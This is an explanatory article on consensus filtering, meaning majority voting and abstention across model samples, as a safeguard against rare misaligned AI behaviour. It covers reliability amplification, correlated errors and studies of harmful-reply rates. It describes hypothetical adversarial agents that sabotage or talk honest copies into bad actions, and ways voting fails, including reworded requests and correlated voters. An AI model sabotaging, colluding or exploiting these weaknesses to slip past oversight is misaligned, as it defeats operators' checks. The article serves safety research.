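# Consensus filtering as error correction against rare misaligned behaviour

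## What is consensus filtering, and what does it remove?

Consensus filtering is a way to make an AI system more dependable. The operator collects several responses to the same request, from one model sampled repeatedly, several copies of an agent, or several different models. A consensus filter is any rule that compares the responses and keeps only what enough of them agree on. Developers use these filters mostly to get more right answers in mathematics and similar subjects. They are also of interest for AI safety because a model that nearly always behaves well may still occasionally do something damaging, and comparing that response with others to the same request can identify it.

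Consensus filtering catches every deviation, meaning any output that differs from what most samples or agents produce on the same request, even if that output is right. A deviation is a harmful deviation if acting on it would do damage. It is warranted dissent if evidence, reasoning or the values that the system should serve support it better than they support the majority's output. When the most frequent answer is wrong, the vote has produced a false majority, and a filter that follows the vote passes the error on.

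### From juries to language models

The mathematics behind consensus filtering dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that settle a two-way question by majority vote. If the jurors vote independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, then a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If that probability is below one half, adding jurors makes the verdict less likely to be right, so the best jury has one member.

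The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) applied the idea to machinery in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. To build a reliable machine from parts that each fail occasionally, he proposed feeding the same input to several identical machines and accepting the output that most of them gave. A "majority organ" takes three input lines and passes on the state that at least two of them share. This improves reliability if errors on the three lines are independent and the lines all carry the same signal when everything works. Without those conditions, von Neumann could guarantee only that the error probabilities add up. The error rate also has a lower limit, because the last component in the chain can itself fail, and copying the earlier components does not correct that. In 1962 Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed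 computers with three identical modules in place of one, and called the majority organ a voting circuit.

Consensus filtering suits language models because they draw each piece of their output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that prompts a model to reason step by step, samples many lines of reasoning, and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Weighting each vote by the probability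 the model gave to its own output made almost no difference (74.1%), since the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

In AI safety, the same technique is called reliability amplification. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* calculates that if a model behaves in an unintended way 1% of the time, a task that needs ten of its decisions to all go right will fail 9.6% of the time. Redundancy and voting reduce this risk. In the chapter's medical example, three instances of a model assess the same patient's symptoms separately, and a diagnosis is accepted if two of them reach it.

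### Forms of the filter

Self-consistency, introduced by Wang and colleagues, samples one model many times and returns its most frequent answer. It is the simplest consensus filter and needs no second model, extra training or labelled data. However, it does need answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. All the votes also come from one model, so if that model has a fixed misconception, it will repeat it in most samples and the filter will return it.

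Extra votes sometimes add little because voters tend to make the same errors, which are called correlated errors. Voting among different models is an attempt to get around that. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared it with self-consistency, using twelve candidate solutions that one model, Qwen3-235B, wrote for each problem. Self-consistency picked the most common answer among the twelve. In the other method, a panel of models from other developers each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work, and the panel's most common answer decided which candidate to keep. On 674 olympiad mathematics problems, self-consistency chose correctly 65.4% of the time and the panel 72.6%. Liu's explanation is that separately trained models make different mistakes, so their wrong answers are less likely to agree. On 198 graduate-level science questions, where the models share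 more of their misconceptions, the gap shrank to 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

A stricter filter returns an answer only when every model agrees. Returning nothing when agreement is insufficient is called abstention, and its drawback is that some requests go unanswered. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, Liu's four-model panel was unanimous 85% of the time and right in 99.5% of those cases, compared with 95.6% when it had to answer every problem. On the science questions, the panel was unanimous on only 26 of the 198, and six of those 26 answers were wrong.

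The difference between voting and abstaining is larger for agents, which take many steps and use tools. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require searching through several documents. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, to 87–88%, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained almost nothing from either rule. Mehta attributes the small gain from majority voting to early mistakes that commit a run to a bad path and that other runs tend to repeat.

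Both of these experiments measure accuracy. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) instead propose agreement plus abstention as a safety measure, for an operator who has several models and suspects that some may be malicious but doesn't know which. Their procedure releases an output only if enough of the models were likely to produce it. This may discard the best output, which they regard as unavoidable because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one".

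Voters can also judge answers instead of producing them. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol had one model propose an output and several checkers vote on whether it was acceptable. If fewer than a set number approve, the model tries again. They tested this on a customer-service chatbot that had been told not to reveal a password, using GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A particular attack extracted the password in 11 of 50 attempts. With six checkers and a requirement of four approvals, 32 of 1,000 accepted replies were unsafe. Unlike self-consistency, this method doesn't require good replies to be more common than bad ones. It relies on checkers approving good replies more readily.

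Two other rules limit the majority's power. A veto rule lets one or a few objections stop an action. An override replaces the majority's answer with another. It counts as a rescue if it corrects an error and as a regression if it introduces one.

Agreement can also select training data. The model answers an unlabelled question several times, and the training program treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards the samples that match it. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, instead show a frozen copy of the model a solution that reaches the majority answer, and let this better-informed copy teach the original word by word. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a variant with abstention, in which an answer earns a reward only if the votes clearly concentrate on it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models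 beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states the limit that all these methods share: the label comes from the model itself, with no independent guarantee that it is correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines what happens when the behaviour that training makes consistent is bad. Training on the consensus makes the model less likely to produce a lone output again, whereas a filter at the time of use only discards that output once.

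### Rare everywhere, or certain somewhere

How much consensus filtering helps depends on how a model's failures are spread over requests, which an average failure rate does not show. The effect of a vote on a given request depends on the per-request failure rate, which is the probability that one sample misbehaves on that request. This probability is written ε when it is small.

Suppose two assistants, P and Q, are tested on the same 1,000 requests. P has a 1% chance of misbehaving on each request, while Q always misbehaves on ten particular requests and never on the others. An auditor who runs the list once will find about ten failures in either assistant and report a rate of 1% for both. If the auditor runs the list five times, P's failures will be spread across different requests, nearly always with one failure in five runs, while Q will fail all five times on the same ten. A majority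 vote over five samples cuts P's rate to about one in 100,000, provided that the failures are independent, but leaves Q's at 1%.

Q shows a systematic failure, meaning misbehaviour that most samples or models show on the same request. Sampling Q more often does not help, and adding other models to the vote helps only if they behave well on the ten requests where Q does not. In some intermediate cases, voting makes the outcome worse. If a model misbehaves on some request 70% of the time, a single sample has a 30% chance of being good, and a majority vote lowers that chance, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for jurors who are more often wrong than right.

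The safety literature has separate names for these problems. *Iterated Amplification* uses "reliability amplification" for lowering the probability that a generally well-behaved system fails, and "security amplification" for making the inputs on which it behaves badly harder to find. Voting is a tool for reliability amplification. A vote among copies of Q offers no protection against someone who knows one of Q's ten requests and submits it on purpose.

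Real models show a mixture of both patterns, at least in their ordinary mistakes. In Mehta's experiment with search questions, each model answered between 5.5% and 10% of the questions wrongly in runs that hardly varied. These cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25% of those made by Llama 3.1 70B, which was the least consistent of the four models and gained the most from voting. The figures are somewhat too high because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong over details such as an ampersand in a name. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the supposed errors were grading mistakes of this kind. More importantly, a wrong answer to a trivia question is not misbehaviour, and harmful actions could be spread across requests quite differently.

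### Two votes of four to one

For example, a company might have five copies of an assistant handle each request, with software carrying out whatever the majority proposes.

In case A, the request concerns an incoming invoice. Four copies propose filing it for approval, and the fifth proposes paying it immediately to an account that nobody at the company has seen before. The vote is 4 to 1, so the software files the invoice and does not pay it.

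In case B, a manager asks for old records to be deleted. Four copies vote to delete them. The fifth declines because it opened a folder that the others did not and found a court order requiring the company to keep them. The vote is again 4 to 1, so the software deletes the records and the company breaks the order.

The filter removes both the harmful payment in case A and the warranted refusal in case B because each is rare on its request. In case B, the majority shows the systematic failure. If the assistant seldom opens the folder, five fresh copies would probably vote the same way, or 5 to 0. Von Neumann described this property of the majority organ with approval, writing that it "suppresses a single incoming impulse as well as a single incoming non-impulse". In a circuit where all three lines should carry the same signal, a lone line that differs is faulty. But an assistant can also differ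 from the other copies because it has read one more document, and the vote count is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Unanimity with abstention would have avoided the damage in both cases. The payment would not have gone out, the records would have survived, and a person would have had to look at each request. But that rule also halts the harmless filing of the invoice and everything else the copies disagree on. At the rates of disagreement Mehta measured in agents, people would have to take back a large share of the work. The rule also protects the records only because doing nothing was safe in that case. If the court had ordered the company to destroy them by that evening, and only one copy had that information, halting would have been wrong.

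Whether removing the lone output helps on balance depends on how often it is a payment to a stranger, how often it is a refusal based on a court order that the others missed, and how much harm each mistake does. It also remains to be settled whether some rule, perhaps one that uses more than the number of outputs that agree, can remove the payment and keep the refusal.

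## How far can voting reduce a rare failure?

When an output is simply good or bad, a short calculation gives the effect of a vote. Let each sample misbehave with probability ε, independently of the others. A majority of three fails if at least two samples misbehave. Exactly two misbehave with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), because any one of the three can be the good one, and all three misbehave with probability ε³. The sum is the error of the vote:

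3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

A majority of five fails if three, four or five samples misbehave. There are ten ways to pick three samples out of five and five ways to pick four, so the error is

10ε³(1 − ε)² + 5ε⁴(1 − ε) + ε⁵ = 10ε³ − 15ε⁴ + 6ε⁵

When ε is small, the first term outweighs the rest, so three votes reduce the failure rate from ε to roughly 3ε², and five votes reduce it to roughly 10ε³.

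| Error of one sample | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |

When ε is 1%, three votes cut the error by a factor of 34. At 40% they hardly reduce it, and at 60% they increase it. The reduction in error is ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε), which is positive when ε is below one half, zero at one half and negative above it. Voting therefore makes the more likely output even more likely, whether that output is good or bad.

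Voting also takes many more votes to reduce errors when ε, the error rate of each vote, is close to one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a standard bound. If each vote is right with probability p > ½, a majority of n votes errs with probability at most e^(−2n(p − ½)²). Guaranteeing an error probability below one in a thousand with this bound takes about 350 votes when ε is 40%, and about 35,000 when ε is 49%.

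With more than two possible answers, the winner only needs more votes than any single rival. A right answer that a model gives 40% of the time wins easily if the model's mistakes are scattered over dozens of different wrong answers, but loses if they are all the same. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, prove that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the accuracy of the vote goes to zero as the number of samples grows. They tested voting with Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On two of them, accuracy rose with the number of votes and then levelled off. On the third, the model gave the wrong answer, 2, more often than the right answer, 4, and accuracy fell as the number of samples increased to 30. The model could still solve that problem by revising its own solution over several rounds, which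 succeeded in three of five trials, compared with one of five for voting, though five trials is a small sample.

### Errors add up over long tasks

If each decision has a 1% chance of failure, the risk that a task fails grows with its length. The ten-decision task from *Iterated Amplification* fails 9.6% of the time, and a task of a hundred decisions fails 63% of the time. If three samples vote on every decision, those figures drop to 0.3% and 2.9%. A task of a thousand decisions would still fail 26% of the time with three votes on each, and about 1% of the time with five.

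These figures treat failures at different steps as independent. Aksu notes that even without that assumption, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. If ten decisions each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%. An operator can therefore choose an acceptable total and divide it among the steps.

Voting on each decision prevents more failures than voting only on final results. Suppose three copies each carry out all ten decisions, and the operator compares only their final results. Each copy fails 9.6% of the time. In the worst case, where failed copies all give the same wrong result, the majority fails 2.6% of the time, almost nine times the rate for voting on each decision. With a hundred decisions, a vote on final results comes too late, because each copy is by then more likely to have failed than succeeded.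 In the same worst case, that vote raises the failure rate from 63% to 70%.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' success on long tasks falls geometrically with the number of steps, at a rate set by the reliability of a single step. Larger models have more reliable steps, but the improvement levels off well short of perfect reliability. The risk of failing at the next step also rises as a run goes on, so a calculation that assumes a constant ε underestimates the risk of failure in long runs. Success fell faster when agents could see less of their earlier work.

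### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step voting on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the stack is on the third peg. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, single models that had to write out the full list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

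Meyerson and colleagues made separate calls for each move to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was not among the strongest at the time. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and those from the winning reply went into the prompt for the next step. Each prompt therefore included very little of the earlier work, which did not matter here because the next move depends only on the current position and the previous move.

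For each step, the program kept sampling until one reply was k votes ahead of every other. The reliability of this rule has a simple formula. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, the right answer wins with probability

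p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The error rate for replies of ordinary length was on the order of one in a thousand. If it were exactly that, a lead of two votes would leave about one expected error in the whole solution, and a lead of three would leave a 0.1% chance of any error. Each additional vote in the lead multiplies the odds of a correct step by 999, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. On most steps the first three votes agreed and sampling stopped there, so almost all the extra votes went to disputed steps.

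The researchers also discarded and redrew any reply that ran past 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or broke the required format. The model was wrong about 10% of the time in replies longer than roughly 700 tokens, often because its reasoning had gone wrong early and then become circular. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they mattered because they tended to occur on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most in the whole run. When the researchers counted overlong replies as votes and repaired badly formatted ones, they found many more of these double errors. Discarding those replies removed a good part of them.

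The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A simpler rule, which accepts the first reply to collect three votes, would also have produced a perfect solution from the same samples. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes the error-free run to combining small steps with a separate vote on each. With larger steps, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because each added move makes two samples less likely to agree exactly on the whole sequence.

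Step 10,241 nearly went wrong. The program needed 18 votes to decide it, far more than at any other step. In the published samples, two of the three competing replies proposed the same illegal move, placing disk 13 on the peg that held disk 14, because the model had overlooked the smaller disks on top. Those two replies described the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate answers. Further samples confirmed that the correct reply was the most common, but only by a small margin. Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why this position was so much harder than others that looked just like it. Before the main run, they had sampled 10,000 steps twice and found none on which both attempts failed. At one error per thousand steps, each pass would have contained only about ten errors, so the check could rule out errors that often recur on the same step, but not a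 few bad positions among a million.

The experiment shows that voting can make a fallible model extremely reliable at carrying out a plan. The plan was in the prompt, and the model did not have to choose between several reasonable moves. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the model break the problem down itself and vote on the proposed breakdowns. Raising the number of votes required brought accuracy to 100% on problems with five-digit numbers and 95% on those with six-digit numbers. The researchers also expect safety benefits, since an agent that sees only one small step has little room to do damage or collude with others. Neither experiment tested this, because the errors that voting removed were slips in following instructions and no agent had a reason to sabotage the result.

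### Christiano's reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered the case of sabotage in 2016. He wanted to build a strong AI system by combining many decisions of a weaker one, training a new model on the result, and repeating the process. Combining decisions multiplies the failure rate. If each round raises the risk tenfold, say from 1% to 10%, a few rounds make the system useless even if the initial risk is very low. He called the missing step, which would bring the failure rate back down, reliability amplification.

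In Christiano's model, each agent is aligned (it honestly tries to help) with probability 1 − ε and is an adversary with probability ε. His proposal draws three agents, lets them talk, and then has each propose an action. Each agent votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three agents are aligned, the chosen action is fine. If two or three are adversaries, the group fails, but that happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, as in the simple majority vote. The probability of exactly one adversary is about 3ε. In that case, choosing among the three proposals at random would pick the bad one a third of the time, so the total failure rate would be about ε, no better than a single agent's.

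How much voting reduces failures therefore depends on whether two aligned agents can recognise a bad proposal. If they always can, voting fails only when there are two or more adversaries, and the failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε². If a lone adversary's proposal still wins one time in ten, the failure rate at ε = 1% is about 0.3%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but ten times the 0.03% that perfect recognition would give. Christiano thought a constant-factor reduction more likely in practice than a quadratic one.

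Squaring the failure rate and cutting it by a constant factor have very different effects when a process repeats. Suppose each round takes a vote of three on each of ten decisions, then combines the results. In the ideal case, a round turns a failure rate of ε into about 30ε². A rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round, below 0.03% after two, and keeps falling. If the rate starts above about 3.3%, however, it rises with every round. If voting only cuts failures by a constant factor, that factor must be at least ten to keep the rate from rising, because each round combines ten decisions.

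Christiano listed several obstacles that ordinary redundant computing does not face:

- There may be many acceptable answers. Suppose that an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't agree on any of them, the bad answer is no rarer than each good one, and no vote can bring the error below 1%. Comparing pieces of free-form text raises this problem in nearly every request.
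- The agents may have unequal abilities. An adversary much more capable than its two colleagues may talk them into a bad action, or tip the choice between their two honest proposals towards the one with a flaw they can't see.
- Decisions may come in a sequence. Three honest agents may each have a different long-term plan, and choosing one agent's first action commits the group to a plan that only this agent fully understands. If it later fails, the others can't take over, unless the group has worked out a shared plan beforehand.
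- Discussion uses up effort. Time that agents spend on criticising proposals is time they do not spend on the task.

Towers of Hanoi avoids nearly all of these difficulties. Each position has one correct next move, the voters are copies of one model, each step receives the complete state, and the agents do not discuss anything. The success of Meyerson and colleagues is therefore good evidence that voting reduces errors as the arithmetic predicts, but weak evidence for the harder proposal of using it against rare misaligned behaviour.

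The mixture model also assumes that an aligned agent, as Christiano defined it, behaves well on every input. Whether an agent fails therefore depends on the random draw and not on the request. This leaves out systematic failures, such as when a request contains an argument for sabotage that persuades every copy that reads it. Christiano left these to security amplification, for which he suggested breaking a request into pieces too simple to contain such an argument.

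### When voters fail together

Between pure luck and certain failure lie requests that make every voter somewhat more likely to fail. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe this situation with a hidden score for each voter. Voter j errs on a request when its score Zⱼ falls below a threshold, and the score has a shared part and a private part:

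Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

U is a random number that all voters share on that request, representing whatever makes the request easy or hard for all of them. The number ξⱼ (xi) is specific to voter j and independent of U and of the other voters' numbers. U and ξⱼ both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two square roots give Zⱼ the same distribution. The correlation between any two voters' scores is ρ (rho), which lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 the voters fail independently, and at ρ = 1 they all succeed or fail together.

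The threshold sets the error rate of a single voter. Φ(x) denotes the probability that a standard normal number falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, because such a number falls below −2.33 once in a hundred draws. A threshold of Φ⁻¹(ε) therefore gives each voter an error rate of ε, whatever the value of ρ. In this model, the error of the majority does not go to zero as the number of voters grows without limit. It settles at

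Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

To derive this, hold U fixed at some value u. Only the private numbers still vary, so the voters now err independently, each with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(ε) − √ρ · u) / √(1 − ρ))

As the number of voters grows, the share who err approaches this probability, so the majority errs if the probability is above one half. Φ exceeds one half exactly when the expression inside it is positive, which here means u is less than Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ. Since U is standard normal, it falls below that value with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ), which is the formula.

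For ε = 1% and ρ = 0.5, dividing −2.33 by 0.71 gives −3.29, which corresponds to an error floor of about 0.05%. For ρ = 0.8 the floor is about 0.5%, so even an unlimited number of votes only halves the failure rate. As expected, the floor falls to zero as ρ approaches 0 and rises to ε as ρ approaches 1. Three independent voters have an error rate of 0.03%, which is lower than any number of voters correlated at 0.5 can achieve.

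Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, find the same limit for committees that approve or reject proposals. They also prove that if the scores are correlated both for good and for bad proposals, every rule that uses only the votes has an error that stays above zero.

It is uncertain how well the bell curve describes rare misbehaviour. Turkmen and colleagues tested their model on twelve language models answering medical questions, where the average correlation was 0.55, and it predicted fairly well how often several of them were wrong at once. But those language models got 17% to 34% of the questions wrong. The floor for a 1% failure depends on the far tail of U, the very rare requests that are likely to make every voter fail, and a good fit on common errors is weak evidence about that tail. The figures of 0.05% and 0.5%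 are best read as illustrations of how strongly correlation can matter.

Correlation does not always create a floor, either. Aksu proves that shared causes leave a permanent error only if they can push the voters below an even chance of being right. For example, a model might fail 10.5% of the time on one request in twenty and 0.5% of the time on the rest. Its average failure rate is 1%, and its failures are correlated because they cluster on the risky requests. Voting still drives the failure rate toward zero as voters are added, because no request has a failure rate above one half. Assistant Q from the earlier example has the same average failure rate, but voting cannot reduce it below 1%.

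When all the votes come from one model, its samples on any given request are independent draws. They look correlated across a whole test because some requests are harder than others, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains. As votes are added, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. The floor on the failure rate is therefore the share of requests on which a bad output is the most likely one.

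Even a low floor on the error rate is a serious obstacle on long tasks. If the floor is 0.05% per step and failures at different steps are independent, a thousand-step task fails about 39% of the time, and adding votes doesn't reduce that. For a million-step task where a single vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the Gaussian formula gives about one expected error at ρ = 0.42, even with unlimited votes on every step.

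Beyond that point, the operator has to make the voters less alike. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples, so that one unlucky phrasing does not affect every vote. Turkmen and colleagues select each model by how much information its answers add to those of the models already chosen. On the medical questions, five models selected this way had an error of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

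## Is misbehaviour by current models rare on each request?

Voting reduces failures only on requests where a single sample fails less than half the time, and adding other models helps only if they fail on different requests. Researchers have tested both conditions, but mostly on small or older models and on substitutes for misalignment: replies to harmful requests, inconsistent refusals and wrong exam answers. None of these is sabotage, though replies to harmful requests come closest because developers train models not to give them.

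### Ten thousand replies to each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 requests that a model should refuse, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. A small model trained for the purpose graded how much each reply would help someone with bad intentions.

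| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These counts also give a rough idea of the per-request failure rates. If a request has failure rate ε, at least one of n samples is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. A rate of 1% therefore shows up within 100 samples about 63% of the time, and a rate of 0.01% shows up within 10,000 samples equally often. On a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues also counted how many drew a harmful reply within 100 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B the number was 11. Combining the two counts gives this approximate distribution for that model:

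| Harmful replies | Share of requests | Likely failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None in 10,000 samples | 26% | below 0.03% |
| Some in 10,000 samples, none in 100 | 63% | 0.01% to 3% |
| At least one in 100 samples | 11% | mostly 1% or more |

A request on which Llama misbehaved more than half the time would almost certainly produce a harmful reply within 100 samples. Voting over enough samples would therefore fail on at most about 11% of requests. It would remove the harmful reply from another 63% of requests, which is 85% of those that had one. If Llama misbehaves more than half the time only on requests where its greedy reply is harmful, that 85% rises to 98%. The 85% and 98% figures are rough, because 100 requests is a small subset and a greedy reply is only a hint of what the model does most often.

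With so many samples, grader errors could also matter. A grader that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one reply on 63% of requests even if no reply were harmful. But the same grader flagged a reply from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of requests, so its false alarm rate is at most about one in 50,000, assuming it is equally likely to misclassify refusals from different models. At that rate, false alarms would explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

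Removing these rare failures is valuable when someone can send a request repeatedly. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a person who sends the same request 10,000 times is almost certain to get at least one harmful reply. If the system takes a majority of three samples for each answer, that chance drops to about 3%.

Voting could protect almost every request while barely changing the total number of harmful replies. Suppose that the 1.6% of requests with a harmful greedy reply fail 75% of the time, another 9% of requests fail 3% of the time, and 63% fail 0.1% of the time. The average failure rate is then about 1.5%, and nearly four fifths of all harmful replies come from the 1.6%. A vote over many samples would eliminate failures on the other requests but make the model fail every time on the 1.6%, so the average failure rate would be 1.6%.

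### Small changes in wording

Whether a failure is rare can depend on how a person phrases the request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to break the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but on the worst rewording it was 28%. At that rate, a majority vote of three would still fail 19% of the time. On the subset of 100 requests, the share that drew a harmful reply from Llama within 100 samples rose from 11% to 61% when the researchers used the worst rewording of each.

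If only a few phrasings of a request are dangerous, an operator could guard against them by rewording the request between samples, as Meyerson and colleagues suggested.

To decide where voting is safe, an operator needs to know the failure rate on each request, and drawing 10,000 samples every time is expensive. Angell and colleagues found a cheaper method. They altered the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely, sampled k replies x₁, …, xₖ from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

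estimated ε = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the reply under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful reply that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original counts as one hundredth of a reply. With this correction, 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models.

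A test set will still miss the worst requests that a model receives in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They found that with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the logarithm of the highest failure rate shrinks towards zero by a constant factor. For example, if one request in 100 fails at least 1% of the time and one in 1,000 fails at least 10% of the time, the logarithm has halved, which is the same as taking the square root of the rate. One request in 10,000 should then fail at least 32% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 56%.

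In this example, voting could reduce the rate of misbehaviour on every request in a test of 1,000, but would increase it on some requests in a deployment of a million. The forecasts are often too imprecise to show whether a rate exceeds one half. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the highest rate among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten.

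### Requests on which the model is undecided

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of four temperatures (which control how random the sampling is) and five random seeds. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

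On more than half of these prompts, at least 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, so a vote would nearly always give the same result. Some of the disagreement between labels came from the judge. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 89% of the replies that both labelled. Even with greedy decoding, which should be almost deterministic, the labels changed on 5% to 12% of prompts.

For about 8% of the prompts, the replies were close to evenly split, with the most common label on only 8 to 12 of the 20. Most of these prompts concerned copyright. Of the 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 replies shared a label, and the model complied fully in 46% of its replies. For hacking, 22% of prompts were unstable, compared with 20% for misinformation and none for self-harm, although there were only 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen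 suggests that models are inconsistent where the boundary of harm is unclear.

On the copyright prompts, a vote picks one response when the model's replies are split, but it doesn't make that response any better justified. In one case, 2 replies refused, 11 complied partly and 7 complied fully. A vote over all 20 returns partial compliance, while a vote over three could easily return full compliance. It is also unclear which replies are the harmful deviations, because that depends on a policy the model's training did not settle. Abstention fits these cases better, because disagreement among samples is a good reason to ask a person.

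### Random and systematic error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard tool from statistics to measure how much of a model's error is random. They divide the error into bias, which is the error of the model's average behaviour over many samples, and variance, which is how much single samples scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

In the simplest case, a harmful reply to a request scores 1 and a good reply scores 0. If the failure rate on that request is ε, the average score is also ε, so the squared bias is ε² and the variance is ε(1 − ε). These add up to a total error of ε, of which variance makes up a share of 1 − ε. By this measure, the error of assistant P from the earlier example is 99% variance, and the error of assistant Q, which always fails on the same ten requests, is all bias.

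Averaging E independent samples divides the variance by E, because deviations in different directions partly cancel. It does not change the average behaviour, so the bias stays the same. Hägele and colleagues tested this on graduate-level science questions with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The model answered each question 320 times, each time giving a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these answers in groups of up to 32. The variance fell as 1/E and the bias did not change.

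A majority vote over many samples averages them and then rounds the result to 0 or 1. It therefore removes a small bias that averaging alone would leave in place, but it makes failure certain when the bias is above one half.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They found that the share of error due to variance grew with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of its actions. When asked about being disconnected, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. Larger models were not reliably more consistent in their mistakes. In the Qwen3 family, the share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more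 than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

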